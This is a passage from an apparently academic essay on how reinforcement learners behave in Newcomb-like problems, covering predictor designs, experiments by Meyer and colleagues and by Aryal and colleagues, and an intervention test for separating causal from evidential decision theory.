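A predictor with access only to the probabilities usually fills the box in rounds when the learner experiments by taking both boxes, so the experiment makes two-boxing look attractive. A predictor that predicts the experiment leaves the box empty. REINFORCE responds as a value-based learner does. At any q between 0 and 1, it moves towards two-boxing against the first predictor and equally strongly towards one-boxing against the second.

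The researcher's description of the iterated problem fits a predictor of individual actions. In that description, the agent's action affects a hidden state, which then affects what the agent finds in the box. The convergence claim is plausible for that problem, but it doesn't extend to a predictor that reads probabilities.

Bell and colleagues think the version with probabilities is more realistic for AI, because a program can act pseudo-randomly while someone with its source code knows the probability of each action. But a program's pseudo-random numbers are computed. Neal notes that a predictor could copy an artificial agent running on a digital computer, run the copy in the same artificial environment on a faster machine, and predict the choice perfectly. If the copy includes the state of the random-number generator, the predictor learns the action as well as the probabilities.

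This design comes closest to the original problem. The program fills the box before the agent acts, and overriding the agent's choice afterwards wouldn't change the contents. The choice is still evidence about the box, even for an agent that knows its own probabilities, because the same random draw determines both the agent's choice and the duplicate's. CDT therefore recommends taking both boxes and EDT recommends taking one, provided the agent knows that it isn't the duplicate or doesn't care what the original gets. But a learner can't tell from its rewards whether the program duplicated it in advance or waited for its choice. It will learn to take one box in both cases, so this doesn't show which theory it follows.

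### Two experiments with fixed accuracy

Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, trained learners with a predictor of fixed accuracy. An underwater robot decides whether to repair one of two leaking oil wells while someone else decides about the other. The payoff for repairing is −2,000 if the prediction is that the other party will also repair and −4,000 if not. The payoff for leaving the leak is −1,000 in the first case and −3,000 in the second. Adding 4,000 to each payoff turns this into Newcomb's problem with M = 2,000 and K = 1,000, where repairing is one-boxing and r is 0.5.

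One learner used SARSA, a relative of Q-learning, and another averaged the payoffs that had followed each action. Both played 10,000 rounds, and Meyer and colleagues averaged the results over 50 runs. The learners chose to repair only when the accuracy was above about 0.75, which is the threshold (1 + r)/2 at which EDT switches. Near this threshold, the SARSA learner chose more or less at random.

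Meyer and colleagues also tried a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs, in which the other player repaired with a fixed probability whatever the learner did. In that game, learners who received only their own payoffs stopped repairing. In the Newcomb version, the action changed the odds of a good outcome, so the learners responded to a relation that a causal decision theorist would also have used. The experiment confirms that ordinary learners one-box when the forecast tracks their individual actions, but it doesn't distinguish between the two theories.

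The 2026 experiment by Aryal and colleagues uses a policy-reading predictor. Their agent is infra-Bayesian, meaning that where it can't assign probabilities to its hypotheses, it judges each policy by the worst of them. The prizes are 10 and 1. With predictor accuracy c, a policy that takes one box with probability q earns on average

10 × [(2c − 1)q + (1 − c)] + (1 − q)

This rises with q when 10(2c − 1) > 1, or c > 0.55, which is again (1 + r)/2. At exactly 0.55, every policy earns the same. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent took one box when the accuracy was above 0.55 and both boxes when it was below.

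The agent didn't have to learn this, because Aryal and colleagues gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. It calculated the value of each policy on a list and picked the best. Aryal and colleagues conclude that it takes one box for the correct reason, unlike an evidential agent. But the agent's model already included the policy's effect on the forecast, and its worst-case rule made no difference because it had only one hypothesis to consider. Any program that compared whole policies using the same model would have taken one box, including a causal decision theorist that chose its policy before the predictor read it.

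### Checking a design by intervention

A builder can test whether an agent's choices affect its predictor without determining which decision theory the agent follows. The builder forces one choice, holds everything else fixed and measures any change in later predictions.

The builder stops a run at a random round and copies its entire state, including the agent, the predictor, the record and the random-number generators. The round should be random because the effect of a choice can depend on its timing, as it does under batch retraining. The builder then forces the agent to take one box in one copy and both boxes in the other. Both copies continue with training switched off and the same later choices. The difference between their forecasts k rounds later is e(k). The builder can use e(k) to calculate the discounted influence and compare it with r.

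Rewinding only the environment isn't enough because, as Alexander and colleagues point out, an agent that remembers the first path may act differently on the second. A builder who can't copy the agent can force a choice by coin toss in each of many separate runs, but this takes far more data. If forecasts vary for other reasons with a standard deviation of 0.1, measuring a shift of 0.01 with a standard error of 0.0025 takes 6,400 runs. With exact copies, one pair of runs gives the effect at the round of the forced choice.

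The builder should then repeat the test with a forced policy update, for example by raising the probability of one-boxing from 0.5 to 0.6 and keeping it there. Bell and colleagues give an example of what a test of single actions can miss. Suppose a self-driving car is tested by having it choose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers don't know which it has chosen. The test may show that careful driving prevents enough accidents to justify the slower journeys. But if many such cars always drive carefully and people know it, other drivers may start cutting them off, which slows journeys further and removes some of the safety benefit.

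Leaving training on after a forced choice reveals the path through the weights. The designs should give these results:

| Design | Forced choice, training off | Forced choice, training on | Forced policy update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictor fitted to the agent's history | Later forecasts change | Later forecasts change | Forecasts change gradually |
| Frozen predictor | No change | No change | No change |
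| Sibling copies | No change | Forecasts change in later episodes | Forecast changes once new siblings have run |
| Context swapping | Forecast changes for the next occupant | Forecasts change in other copies too | Forecasts change wherever the learner has played |
| Policy-reading predictor | No change | Later forecasts change | Forecast changes in the same round |

A design can pass the forced-choice test and still fail to separate the theories, as happens with a frozen predictor once the agent has learned to take both boxes. The builder therefore also has to use unforced choices to measure how much more likely a full box is when the agent takes one box than when it takes both. This comparison should cover only rounds in which the agent had the same information. Otherwise, it will include correlations that disappear once the agent's knowledge is held fixed.

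CDT and EDT give different advice if this evidential difference is above r and the discounted influence is below it. The builder can choose the prizes with this in mind. At r = 0.001, a predictor barely better than chance provides enough evidence, but an influence of a thousandth of a box is enough to make a causal decision theorist take one box. At r = 0.5, the influence can be almost half a box without changing CDT's advice, but the predictor has to be right more than 75% of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers.
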